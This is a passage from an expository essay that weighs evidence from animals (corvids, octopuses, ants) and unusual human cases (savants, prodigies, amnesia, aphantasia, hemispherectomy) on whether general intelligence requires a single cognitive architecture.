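Crows, ravens, jays and nutcrackers are corvids, a family of birds. Their last common ancestor with apes lived about 320 million years ago and probably could not plan ahead. Emery and Clayton (2004) argued in *The Mentality of Crows* that corvids nevertheless rival apes in several kinds of reasoning.

Some of Emery and Clayton's best evidence comes from western scrub jays, which hide food and steal from each other. In their experiment, hand-raised jays hid food either in private or while another bird watched, and later recovered it alone. Jays that had stolen in the past moved their food to new hiding places, but only if another bird had watched them hide it. Jays that had never stolen did not do this. All the birds recovered their food in the same conditions, so the thieves must have remembered whether they had been watched. Emery and Clayton suggest that these birds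 used their own experience of stealing to anticipate theft.

Emery and Clayton concluded that corvids and apes share a mental "tool kit" of causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and thinking about the future. Their brains are structured very differently: the cells of an ape's cortex lie in layers, while those of the corresponding region in a bird form clusters. Emery and Clayton called this "divergent brain evolution with convergent mental evolution", though they admitted that the consequences of the structural difference were unclear. Seed, Emery and Clayton later reviewed the evidence in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes* and found that the two groups solve problems with similar speed and flexibility, but that much remained to be learned about how either does it.

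This evidence may support Sloman less than it appears to, because an architecture does not depend on its material. If crows and apes really have the same four tools, and the tools work together in the same way, they may share one architecture built from two kinds of tissue.

### The raven planning experiments

Hiding food might be a narrow instinct, so Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested ravens on two other tasks. Ravens do not regularly use tools, and nobody has seen wild ones barter. Five hand-raised birds took part, four in each task. Each raven learned to use a stone to get food out of a box in one task, and in the other learned over 35 trials to trade a bottle cap to a person for food.

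In the tests, the raven chose from a tray in a different place, with the box or the person out of sight. The tray held the useful object and three useless ones, and the raven could use its choice only after a delay. In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a small piece of food, which the raven could eat at once if it gave up the chance of a better reward later.

| Delay before use | Small piece of food on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the bottle cap | Expected by chance |
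|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | no | 89% | 99% | 25% |
| 17 hours | no | 94% | 100% | 25% |
| 15 minutes | yes | 74% | 73% | 20% |
| almost none | yes | 100% | 100% | 20% |

When the tray held no useful object, the ravens took the small piece of food every time, so they did want it. Each bird had one first test per task, for a total of eight. The ravens chose the useful object in all eight and went on to use it in six.

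Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan about as well as apes and barter better than chimpanzees. They thought such a finding would imply that evolution can repeat a cognitive architecture, which is closer to the single-design view than to Sloman's.

Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, wrote that the raven experiments do not demonstrate planning. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed how the ravens might have succeeded without planning. He simulated an animal that cannot imagine the future. It stores one value for each thing it perceives and another for each action it could take. After every step, it moves these values a fifth of the way towards the value of whatever came next.

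Suppose the large food reward is worth 6 and the box starts at 0. The box is worth 1.2 after one success, 2.16 after two and about 2.9 after three. Picking up the stone leads to the box, so the value of that action rises too, with a lag. With Lind's settings, and ignoring a small cost for effort, that value starts at 1, dips to 0.8 and passes 2 on the sixth trial. The small piece of food is worth 2, so from then on the simulated raven tends to prefer the stone. By Lind's count, the real ravens had at least eight training trials with the stone before the tests began.

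Lind ran the simulation for 500 animals. The simulated ravens reproduced the main pattern, including the dip when the ravens had to turn down food and wait, although they did worse than the real birds with the stone. When he removed the values for things and kept only the values for actions, the simulated ravens increasingly took the small piece of food. So learning only the values of actions does not explain the results, but learning the values of things as well might.

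Osvath and Kabadayi (2018), in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, stood by their conclusion. They defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future that the animal cannot currently perceive, in areas for which it has no predisposition. Lind's simulated animal meets that definition. The definition describes a capability that two very different systems could have, Sloman's deliberative system and a reactive system with a good way of learning what leads to what. We can't tell from the ravens' scores which of these a raven has, and Lind found that the same doubt applies to a well-known experiment on planning in orangutans and bonobos.

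A later test is harder to explain by learned values alone. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues showed crows a baited apparatus, offered them five objects five minutes later, and let them use the apparatus ten minutes after that. Each of the two kinds of apparatus needed a different tool, so a crow could not succeed by always picking the object that had earned it the most food. The crows chose the right tool for the apparatus they had seen. They might still have learned to associate each apparatus with its tool. Boeckle and colleagues acknowledged that two decades of research had produced no consensus on whether animals plan.

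### What bird and mammal forebrains share

A chimpanzee's brain has more than 25 times the volume of a raven's, so it is surprising that ravens do so well. In *Bird brains*, Chappell (2016) describes a likely explanation from a study by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, who counted neurons in parrots and in songbirds, which include corvids such as ravens. These birds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Their neurons are smaller and more tightly packed, and a larger share of them is in the forebrain.

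The proportions between brain regions also differ. The pallium is the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. These are differences in the size of parts, which do not amount to a difference in architecture.

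The wiring is more relevant. Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, used polarised light to map the direction of nerve fibres in bird brains and traced the connections between cells. In areas that had seemed to be just clusters, they found column-like circuits, repeated many times and crossing layer-like regions, much as in a mammal's cortex. But as *Conscious birds* points out, this arrangement occurs only in the sensory areas. It is absent from the region that functions roughly like a mammal's prefrontal cortex, and planning probably depends more on that region.

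Bird and mammal brains look more alike on a larger scale, which is where one would look for an architecture. Shanahan, who wrote *The Space of Possible Minds*, and several neuroscientists analysed the connections between regions of the bird forebrain. They found a core of well-connected hubs surrounded by specialised modules, a network that *The conscious crow* describes as highly similar to that of mammals. *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (2021) also describes the large-scale flow of information in the pigeon's pallium as remarkably similar to a mammal's.

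*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, published in *Science* in 2025, suggests that birds and mammals evolved at least some of these similarities separately, rather than inheriting them all from their common ancestor. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how sensory circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice by working out when each neuron was born and which genes were active in it. Circuits that do equivalent jobs developed at different times and from different regions of the embryo. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares this to the wings of birds and bats, which work alike but form in very different ways. Other parts of the two forebrains may share an origin. Labroots (2025), a science news site, reports that some cells,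 including some in the hippocampus, have similar patterns of gene activity in birds and mammals and may be very old.

Fernando García-Moreno, who led the work, said that evolution had found multiple solutions for building complex brains. The brains do develop differently, but their finished circuits are similar. If two lineages separately evolved much the same circuit, there may be few good ways to do that job, which helps the case for a single best design. But the evidence covers only sensory circuits, and both lineages started from a vertebrate brain that already had the same main divisions.

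Emery and Clayton report that jays, rooks and jackdaws, given a series of similar puzzles, work out a general rule and apply it to the next one, as monkeys and apes do. Pigeons seem to learn each puzzle from scratch. Yet much of the evidence for a mammal-like network in birds comes from pigeons. Unless crows turn out to have a different network, the difference in ability between crows and pigeons probably comes more from the number of neurons and how they are tuned than from architecture. On balance, crows and apes look more like two versions of one broad plan than two different architectures.

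### The octopus

The octopus is a more independent case, because its last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two thirds of them in its arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between the brain and an arm and then stimulated the arm. It extended in almost the same way as in an intact animal, so neurons in the arm can control the details of the movement without the brain.

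This looks like a real difference in architecture, because an octopus's arms do a good deal of work that a vertebrate does in its brain. The arms are not fully independent, though. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues built a transparent maze in which an arm had to leave the water to reach food, so the octopus had to find the right path by sight. Six of the seven octopuses learned to do it. Visual information goes to the central brain, so the brain can evidently guide a single arm when the task requires it.

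Octopuses can also tell shapes apart, open jars and solve simple mazes, and one species carries coconut shell halves to use later as shelter. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses learned which of two coloured balls to attack by watching another octopus choose, though critics questioned the result. Researchers have found much less evidence of planning in octopuses than in ravens or apes. The octopus is good evidence that a different architecture can support flexible learning, but nobody has shown that its abilities are as broad as an ape's.

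### Strengths that suit a niche

Some animals are very good at one thing. The desert ant, for instance, seems to measure how far it has walked by something like counting its steps. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk ten metres from their nest to food, then lengthened some ants' legs with bristle stilts and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts walked about five metres too far, and the ants with shortened legs stopped about four metres too soon.

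The experiment shows that ants have a specialised component, which could fit into many architectures. Desert ants also learn landmarks, so they do not rely on a single method to navigate. Some of the computations that insects use to track their heading closely match those of mammals.

Clark's nutcrackers hide up to 30,000 pine seeds and can find them as much as six months later. According to Emery and Clayton, they are poor at remembering where other birds have hidden food. In one experiment they did no better than chance after a day, while two more sociable species, pinyon jays and Mexican jays, remembered well. This difference fits the birds' niches, because sociable birds have more chances to steal. However, scrub jays are only partly social and also have an excellent memory for other birds' stores. All of these species are corvids, and their memories can differ in what they retain without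 being made of different parts.

The best-known case of an animal outperforming people involves a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed him five numerals at random places on a touchscreen, covered them with white squares after as little as 210 milliseconds, and had him touch the squares in numerical order. He was right about 80% of the time, while university students given the same brief glimpse were right about 40% of the time. But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, and both matched him. The original gap may therefore have come entirely from his extra practice. Even if chimpanzees do have a better memory of this kind, it would be a larger or faster version of something people also have.

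### Many settings, one rhythm

Biologists use the term degeneracy for different structures that produce the same function. The best-known demonstration found many workable settings within one architecture, so it doesn't directly support the idea that many architectures work. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder studied a small circuit that controls stomach muscles in lobsters and crabs. Its neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. The researchers simulated about 20 million versions of the circuit, each with three model neurons and the same layout of possible connections, and varied the electrical properties of the neurons and the strengths of the connections. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm like that of a real lobster, and their settings often differed widely.

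Someone who recorded only the rhythm could not work out the settings that produced it. But the working versions differed only in tuning. They had the same kinds of parts, doing the same jobs in the same overall layout, so two lobsters could differ this much and still have the same architecture. To support Sloman, a study would have to find the same rhythm in circuits that divide the work differently.

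### A general factor within a species

If mice, monkeys and birds each had something like the human general factor, g, a realist about intelligence could argue that one general process underlies all of them. In a 2017 review, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik concluded that such a factor exists in some species, with most of the evidence coming from rodents and primates. In a typical study, researchers give mice several learning tasks and find that those that master one quickly tend to master the others quickly too.

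Animals that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but the tendency is fairly weak. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) gathered 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests and found an average of 0.185, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences on one test therefore account for only about 3% of the differences on another. Combining the tests into one factor can make the relationship look stronger. If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.185, their main factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.185) ÷ 5, or about 35% of the variation, but it would account for 20% even if the tests were uncorrelated.

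Even a strong general factor would reveal little about architecture, because it comes from comparing members of one species, which presumably all have the same architecture. It could reflect anything that makes some individuals better at most tasks, such as good health, faster learning or less fear of a strange room. A factor that held across species would be more interesting, but it could still come from one design with more neurons in some species than in others. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* also warns that skills need not go together. Distant relatives of people, such as scrub jays, do much better than one would expect if apes were simply the animals closest to people on a single scale.

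### How comparisons go wrong

Test scores can make two species look more different in intelligence than they are, because the animals may also differ in what they want, what they can sense and what they have practised. In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that nobody had ruled out such explanations for the apparent differences in intelligence among vertebrates other than humans. Few researchers now accept his view that these vertebrates are equally intelligent, but comparisons between species still face the problem he identified.

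Motivation affects even which animals take part. One of Kabadayi and Osvath's five ravens was too afraid of the box to do the tool task, which shows nothing about whether it could plan. An animal's senses can also affect how it does on a test. Elephants had done poorly at reaching for food with sticks. In 2011 Preston Foerder and colleagues reported that a young elephant called Kandula would not use a stick to get fruit that hung out of reach, but would roll a large cube under the fruit and stand on it. They suggested that an elephant holding a stick in its trunk can't use the trunk to smell and feel for the food.

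Chappell describes a similar problem with a test of self-control. An animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, and the experimenter then replaces it with a transparent one. Animals that reach straight for the food and hit the wall fail the test. Ravens did as well as chimpanzees. Four of the other bird species improved during testing, so some of the failures may have come from unfamiliarity with transparent objects.

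Training may also explain part of the gap between ravens and apes. Lind's simulated apes did worse than his simulated ravens even though both used the same learning rule with the same settings. The apes in the original experiment had received less training and had no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. A researcher who saw only the scores might have concluded that the two species had different minds.

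### Only one fully general species

Someone who believes general intelligence has a single best design could accept all of this and still dismiss it as irrelevant. On this view, ants, octopuses and crows show that many designs work for limited intelligence, but only humans can learn to farm, sail, prove theorems and run a hospital, and all humans may share one architecture. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) also reserves general intelligence for humans, as the last of several transitions in how systems reduce uncertainty. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) says that research on general intelligence "works from a sample of one".

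One reply is that generality comes in degrees. A raven that trades a bottle cap for food is doing something evolution did not directly prepare it for, with the same brain it uses to find food, avoid predators and keep track of rivals. Pothos and Widdows (2025) argue in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that complex language is the only essential ingredient of human intelligence that other animals lack. They attribute science and technology largely to written language, which lets people draw on the knowledge of enormous communities. If they are right, much of people's generality comes from learning from each other, and the architecture of an ape or even a crow might be closer to sufficient for general intelligence than it looks.

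Researchers have raised chimpanzees among people and taught them signs, but none acquired anything like a full human language. Something about the human brain must therefore matter. It could be an additional part, a new link between old parts, or simply more neurons and a longer childhood. Only the first two would be changes of architecture.

The human case is also weak evidence for a single design. Humans are the only species with full general intelligence, and they would have just one architecture whether one or a thousand could support it. Their example therefore cannot help us choose between these possibilities, and Sloman cannot count it in his favour either.

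Bakshi answers the problem with a test of necessity. A property counts as a requirement for general intelligence only if a system without it could not become competent in some substantial class of tasks, and at least two independent fields of research must support it. One candidate is having symbols that connect to things in the world and not only to other symbols. The test could stop people from mistaking accidents of human evolution for requirements. But nobody can observe a general intelligence that lacks the property, so the test relies more on argument than on data. Like any list of necessary functions, a list of the properties that pass would also not determine an architecture.

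Animals can still provide a larger sample for particular components. If ravens and apes both plan by imagining possible futures, evolution has produced that ability at least twice, and biologists can look for what the two versions have in common. If ravens succeed by the kind of learning that Lind describes, they don't belong in the sample, and some of the apes may not either. The octopus would be the most useful addition because its nervous system evolved almost entirely separately from those of birds and mammals, but its planning is currently the least understood.

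## Reading the evidence from extreme human cases

Sloman's other evidence came from people, including Newton, Mozart and savants. People are easier to compare than species because they can all take the same tests and say what they experience. Two people differ in architecture only if one has a large part, or a link between large parts, that the other lacks. Extraordinary talent is poor evidence of such a difference, and people who grew up without an ability that nearly everyone else has are more informative.

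### How uneven ordinary people are

Suppose that vocabulary and spatial reasoning have a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly typical for a pair of mental tests, and that scores on both follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, as on IQ tests. People who score 130 for vocabulary are two standard deviations above average. Their average score for spatial reasoning is 115, because a correlation of 0.5 halves the expected advantage. Their spatial scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.5²), or about 13 points. A spatial score of 100 is 15 points below their average, or 1.15 of these smaller standard deviations, and about 12% of a bell curve lies below that point. So about one in eight people who score 130 for vocabulary are worse than average at spatial reasoning.

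With a correlation of 0.3, the average spatial score of these people falls to 109 and the spread widens to about 14.3 points. About 26% of them score below the population average.

Psychologists usually measure more than two abilities, which makes a low score somewhere even more likely. If ten abilities all correlate with each other at 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average on one has a slightly better than even chance of being below average on at least one of the other nine.

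Uneven profiles would be common even if everyone had the same architecture and differed only in learning and tuning. An uneven profile is therefore evidence of a different architecture only if it is more uneven than these differences would usually produce, and even then there may be another explanation.

### Savants

Savants have a skill far above their general level of ability, often in music, calculation, drawing or memory. Most early research described single cases, but *Savant skills in autism* (Howlin, Goode and colleagues, 2009) studied 137 autistic people with an average age of 24. People counted as having a savant skill if their parents described a skill as outstanding, both for that person and compared with the general population, or if they scored at least one standard deviation above the population average and two above their own average on part of an IQ test. Thirty-nine people,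 or 28.5%, met one of these standards. Nobody with a non-verbal IQ below 50 had a savant skill.

The rate depends heavily on the definition. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* lists an earlier study of 100 autistic teenagers that found a strength in reading or mathematics in 72.7% of them. That study compared each teenager's score only with their own general level. A boy with an IQ of 70 who reads as well as the average teenager has a strength by this standard, but Howlin and colleagues would not have counted him. Daniel and Menashe (2020), in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, analysed a much larger sample of 2,744 autistic children and found at least one reported savant skill in 712, or 26%, which is close to the rate Howlin and colleagues found.

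These rates look too high for ordinary variation to explain. The average non-verbal IQ in Howlin and colleagues' sample was about 70. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, only about 1% of people who score 70 on one will score above 115 on the other. The comparison is rough, because each person had several chances to show a skill and many had IQs well above 70. Still, something about autism probably makes these peaks more likely.

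Kak, in *Artificial and Biological Intelligence*, draws a conclusion much like Sloman's. He cites Oliver Sacks's account of twins with IQs of 60 who could name the weekday of a distant date but could not reliably add or subtract, and he argues that a "monolithic mind" could not have such abilities. This is a fair objection to the idea that one undivided faculty does all of a person's thinking. But a mind with many parts can still have the same parts as other minds. The Common Model, for instance, describes everyone's mind as having separate memories for facts and skills.

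Calendar calculation also requires less than it seems to. A year of 365 days is 52 weeks and one day, so each date moves forward one weekday each year, or two if 29 February falls in between. Since 7 October 2026 is a Wednesday, 7 October 2027 will be a Thursday and 7 October 2028 a Saturday. Between 1901 and 2099, the pattern repeats every 28 years. A person who spends thousands of hours with calendars might absorb these regularities without being able to do school arithmetic.

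Research on what distinguishes savants from other autistic people fits this explanation. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) compared autistic adults with savant skills, autistic adults without them, and people with neither autism nor savant skills. It also had all three groups learn calendar calculation. The savants reported more obsessional behaviour and greater sensory sensitivity than the other autistic adults, and they approached the learning task differently. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants* (2017) reports that autistic children with savant skills had much better working memory than those without. Most people have strong interests and good working memory to a lesser degree.

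Some people acquire such skills late in life. The neurologist Bruce Miller described twelve people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys tissue at the front and sides of the brain, who developed striking artistic or musical abilities as they became ill. The disease is unlikely to have built a new part of the brain, but it may have weakened something that had been holding back an existing ability. It may also have given these people an urge to paint or play music all day, so that they improved through practice.

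### Prodigies and ability tilt

A child prodigy reaches a professional standard in a demanding field, usually before the age of ten. Ruthsatz and Urbach (2012), in *Child prodigy*, gave intelligence tests to eight current or former prodigies. These are the scores of four of them:

| Prodigy | Full IQ | Fluid reasoning | Visual-spatial | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical violinist | 129 | 106 | 126 | 141 |
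| Jazz violinist | 108 | 103 | 71 | 149 |
| Painter | 112 | 100 | 88 | 138 |
| Mathematician | 147 | 118 | 152 | 146 |

All eight were in the top 1% for working memory, but their other scores varied widely, and the painter was below average on visual-spatial tasks. Two had switched from music to another field, one to cooking and the other to art, and quickly excelled again. That would be surprising if their talent came from a special part of the mind for music. A large working memory would help in all of these fields, and it is a larger version of something everyone has.

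Ruthsatz and Urbach found their prodigies through television, the internet and referrals, and they did not give the intelligence test to a comparison group. Ruthsatz later tested 18 prodigies, with similar results. According to Scientific American's *What Makes a Prodigy?*, their IQs ranged from 100 to 147, and their working memory scores averaged 148 for the musicians, 135 for the mathematicians and 132 for the artists.

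In *What Makes Musical Prodigies?*, Marion-St-Onge, Weiss and colleagues (2020) compared 19 current or former musical prodigies with 35 other musicians and 16 non-musicians. The average IQ of each group was between 113 and 120, and the prodigies had no significant advantage in IQ or working memory. They reported more flow, a state of absorbed and enjoyable concentration, than musicians who had started equally young. They had also practised more by the age of 14, an average of 4,563 hours compared with 2,027, but about half of the prodigies had practised no more than their peers. Marion-St-Onge and colleagues suspect that prodigies are born with differences in the brain networks for hearing and movement, and place prodigies at the high end of a range that includes all musicians.

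The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth had a much larger sample of talented people. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) followed 2,409 people for more than 25 years, all of whom had scored in the top 1% for ability on the SAT, an American university entrance test, by the age of 13. They added each child's mathematical and verbal scores to get a level, and subtracted the verbal score from the mathematical one to get a tilt. For example, a child with 650 in mathematics and 450 on the verbal part has a level of 1,100 and a tilt of +200, while a child with those scores swapped has the same level but a tilt of −200.

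Level helped predict how much people would achieve, and tilt helped predict in what field. Those who tilted towards mathematics were more likely to produce scientific and technical work such as patents, and those who tilted the other way were more likely to publish literature. A test taken at 13 predicted careers decades later, which is good evidence that capability profiles are stable and matter.

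However, this is weak evidence about architecture. All of these children could do both kinds of task unusually well, and tilt measures only the balance between them. Their interests may also have increased the difference. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes how researchers on the same project predicted scientific eminence from mathematical tilt together with strong theoretical and economic interests. A child who prefers mathematics to literature will spend more time on mathematics, and after twenty years much of the difference between the two abilities may come from learning.

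### Four explanations of the general factor

The calculations about uneven profiles took the correlations between abilities as given. Psychologists disagree about what causes these correlations, and each explanation suggests something different about how the mind is organised.

Charles Spearman, who discovered g in 1904, thought that a single cause, something like a supply of mental energy, affected performance on all the tests. Later researchers have proposed processing speed or working memory instead. If any of these proposals is right, the human architecture has a central resource that every kind of thinking uses, and people differ in how much of it they have.

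Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general ability. He imagined a mind made of many small, independent elements, or "bonds", with each test drawing on a sample of them. If there are 100 bonds and each test uses 50 chosen at random, two tests will share about 25. Half of what determines one score then also determines the other, so the correlation is about 0.5. In this model, a person with a high g has many good bonds. In 2009 David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn showed that test scores alone could not settle whether Thomson or Spearman was right.

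Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is a compromise. It holds that every test requires some specialised processes and some general ones, such as controlling attention. The general processes act as bottlenecks, so someone who loses track of the steps in a geometry problem will get it wrong however well they can picture the shapes. Scores on different tests correlate because many of the tests depend on the same few general processes, although no single process is involved in all of them.

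Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. A girl with a large vocabulary understands more explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. Rogier Kievit and colleagues found some support for this in 2017, when they tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on two occasions. Those who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa.

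All four explanations are compatible with a single human architecture, but none proves there is one. They differ on whether that architecture has a centre. Damage to the central resource should harm every ability if Spearman's common cause is right, while under Thomson's bonds theory the harm should depend mostly on how many bonds are lost. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues tested 80 people with brain damage and found that the loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, depended mainly on damage to a particular network in the frontal and parietal lobes. This result counts against interchangeable bonds and fits either a common cause or a few shared bottlenecks.

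### What brain damage can show about the parts of a mind

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville tried to cure the epilepsy of 27-year-old Henry Molaison, known in the scientific literature as H.M., by removing much of the hippocampus and the tissue around it on both sides of his brain. For the rest of his life, Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events. Yet his IQ two years later was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done it before.

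Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which damage removes one ability and leaves another, a dissociation. It suggests that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. But remembering an event might be harder than learning to trace a star, in which case mild damage to a single memory system could affect only the harder task. To rule this out, researchers look for a patient with the opposite pattern.

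Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire found a double dissociation in 1996. They asked people to predict rain or sunshine from cards that were only partly reliable. People with amnesia gradually learned to predict well but remembered little about the training session. People with Parkinson's disease remembered the session but learned to predict poorly. This result is good evidence for separate systems, and it also agrees with the Common Model. The patients were informative because researchers assumed that they had started with the same parts as everyone else.

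This method can mislead because neurologists tend to publish their most striking cases, some of which may reflect ordinary variation. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, about 5% of healthy people have scores that differ by 30 points or more. A patient with such a gap after a stroke may have had it before the stroke. Patients also compensate for lost abilities. Someone who no longer recognises faces may identify friends by their voices or their walk, and so appear to have kept the ability.

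The tests may not detect a loss. Molaison's IQ stayed high partly because IQ tests rely little on forming new long-term memories. A researcher who had seen only that score would have missed his severe amnesia.

Even a double dissociation doesn't always reveal two separate parts. In 1995 David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that he had trained to read words. The network had no separate components for abstract and concrete words, but its processing was unevenly distributed, so some kinds of damage affected abstract words more and others affected concrete words more.

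The greatest difficulty in using these cases as evidence about general intelligence is that most patients developed normally before their injury. Molaison had 27 years to learn English, arithmetic and manners before his surgery. His case shows that a person can keep a high IQ after losing the ability to form new memories of events, but it doesn't show that a child could become intelligent without ever having that ability.

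### People who grew up without an ability

In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had suffered damage to the hippocampus early in life, one of them at birth. None could reliably remember what had happened during the day, but all attended mainstream schools, learned to speak and read, and acquired low average to average factual knowledge. So a child can acquire most ordinary knowledge and skills without a normal memory for events. However, they still got lost, forgot appointments and could rarely be left alone, so their wide range of abilities was not enough for an independent adult life.

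Others manage much better. In 2015 Daniela Palombo and colleagues reported on three healthy adults who had never been able to relive events from their past. They knew facts about their lives, as one knows facts about a historical figure, but could not picture themselves in those events. They had jobs and did well on most tests of memory and thinking, but had difficulty reproducing complex drawings from memory. The researchers called the condition severely deficient autobiographical memory.

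Aphantasia, a lifelong inability to form mental images, is easier to study because it is more common. Adam Zeman and colleagues named it in 2015 in a report on 21 people. The condition is defined by what people say about their own experience, so in 2022 Lachlan Kay and colleagues measured people's pupils to test whether those with aphantasia lack imagery or only describe ordinary imagery differently. Most people's pupils shrink a little when they imagine a bright shape. The pupils of people with aphantasia did not, though they reacted normally to bright shapes that people actually saw.

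Aphantasia, the lack of visual imagery, seems to have little effect on performance. In 2021 Rebecca Keogh and colleagues found that people with aphantasia were about as accurate as others on visual working memory tasks, but reported using different strategies, such as putting what they saw into words. The same year, Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues asked people to draw photographs of rooms from memory. Those with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour than others, but positioned the objects just as accurately.

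These results have at least three possible explanations. People with aphantasia may lack a link that lets memory activate the visual system, which would be a difference in architecture by the rule of scale. The link may be present but weak, which would be a difference in tuning. Or they may form images without being conscious of them, although the pupil experiment makes this less likely. If the link is missing, aphantasia gives Sloman a good example of two plainly viable human architectures that do much the same things.

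### Reasoning without language

Language is a harder case because many philosophers have thought that people reason in it. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. The men could not reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man". Yet they could subtract and divide, where the order of the numbers matters, and solve problems with brackets. Either the system they used to follow the structure of a sum had never handled the structure of sentences, or it had once handled both and no longer worked for sentences.

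Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed this kind of evidence in 2024. People with severe aphasia can also play chess, work out causes and understand what others believe. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond strongly to language respond little to arithmetic or logic puzzles. The three researchers concluded that language is mainly a tool for communication and that people do not need it to think.

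This evidence strongly suggests that language and reasoning are separate parts of the adult human architecture, but it doesn't show that a person could develop the same reasoning without language. Varley's patients had learned arithmetic in words long before their strokes. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional spoken or signed language and communicated with gestures of their own. These adults had jobs and handled money, but they could not reliably match the number of objects in a set larger than three. They apparently had the parts needed for exact arithmetic but lacked the number words that would have helped them use those parts.

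We can learn which parts are necessary by studying people who lack some part of the standard arrangement. These cases are less useful for finding out whether a different arrangement would work as well, because the person usually has the rest of the standard one.

### Half a brain, a compressed brain and a blind person's visual cortex

In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the cerebral cortex, usually to stop severe epilepsy. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had the operation between the ages of three months and eleven years. They compared these scans with scans of six healthy adults and of about 1,500 other people in a database. The remaining hemisphere contained the usual networks, such as those for vision, movement and attention, and the regions within each network were connected normally. Connections between networks were stronger than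 usual.

These six people had lost half of their brain tissue, and someone who saw only a photograph of the brain would have expected a very different mind. But the main parts and connections seem to have survived, which supports the view that humans share one architecture and that it can develop in quite different amounts of brain.

The six were unusually capable, however, and many people have serious disabilities after the operation. Michael Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested how well a larger group of 40 patients could tell words apart and faces apart. In most adults, the left hemisphere is better at recognising words and the right is more involved in recognising faces. The patients averaged above 80% on both tasks, whichever hemisphere they had kept, but they did significantly worse than people with two hemispheres. Either hemisphere can evidently learn both tasks, perhaps with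 less room for each. On these tasks, a one-hemisphere brain is therefore viable but not optimal.

In a much-reported 2007 paper, Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a 44-year-old civil servant in France, married with two children, who had come to hospital with a weak leg. Fluid had built up in his skull and pressed his brain into a thin layer around the edge. Doctors had treated him for the same condition, hydrocephalus, when he was a baby. His IQ was 75, with a verbal score of 84 and a non-verbal score of 70.

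The scans showed only where his brain tissue was, so they don't establish that most of his brain was missing, as some newspapers reported. Slow pressure can squash and stretch tissue without destroying all of it, and nobody counted his neurons or mapped his connections. His job and family life show that a brain can work tolerably well in a very unusual shape, but they give no reason to think that its parts did different jobs from those in other brains. He also had not escaped all harm, since his IQ was 75.

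In people born blind, the visual cortex is present but has a different use. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2011) scanned blind and sighted adults as they listened to speech. In the blind participants, parts of the left visual cortex responded much as language areas do, with more activity for sentences than for lists of unconnected words. These parts also had stronger functional connections with frontal language areas than in sighted participants. The visual cortex activity appears to help blind people use language. In 2004, Amir Amedi and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the visual cortex while people thought of verbs to go with nouns. The disruption caused more mistakes in blind people but not in sighted people.

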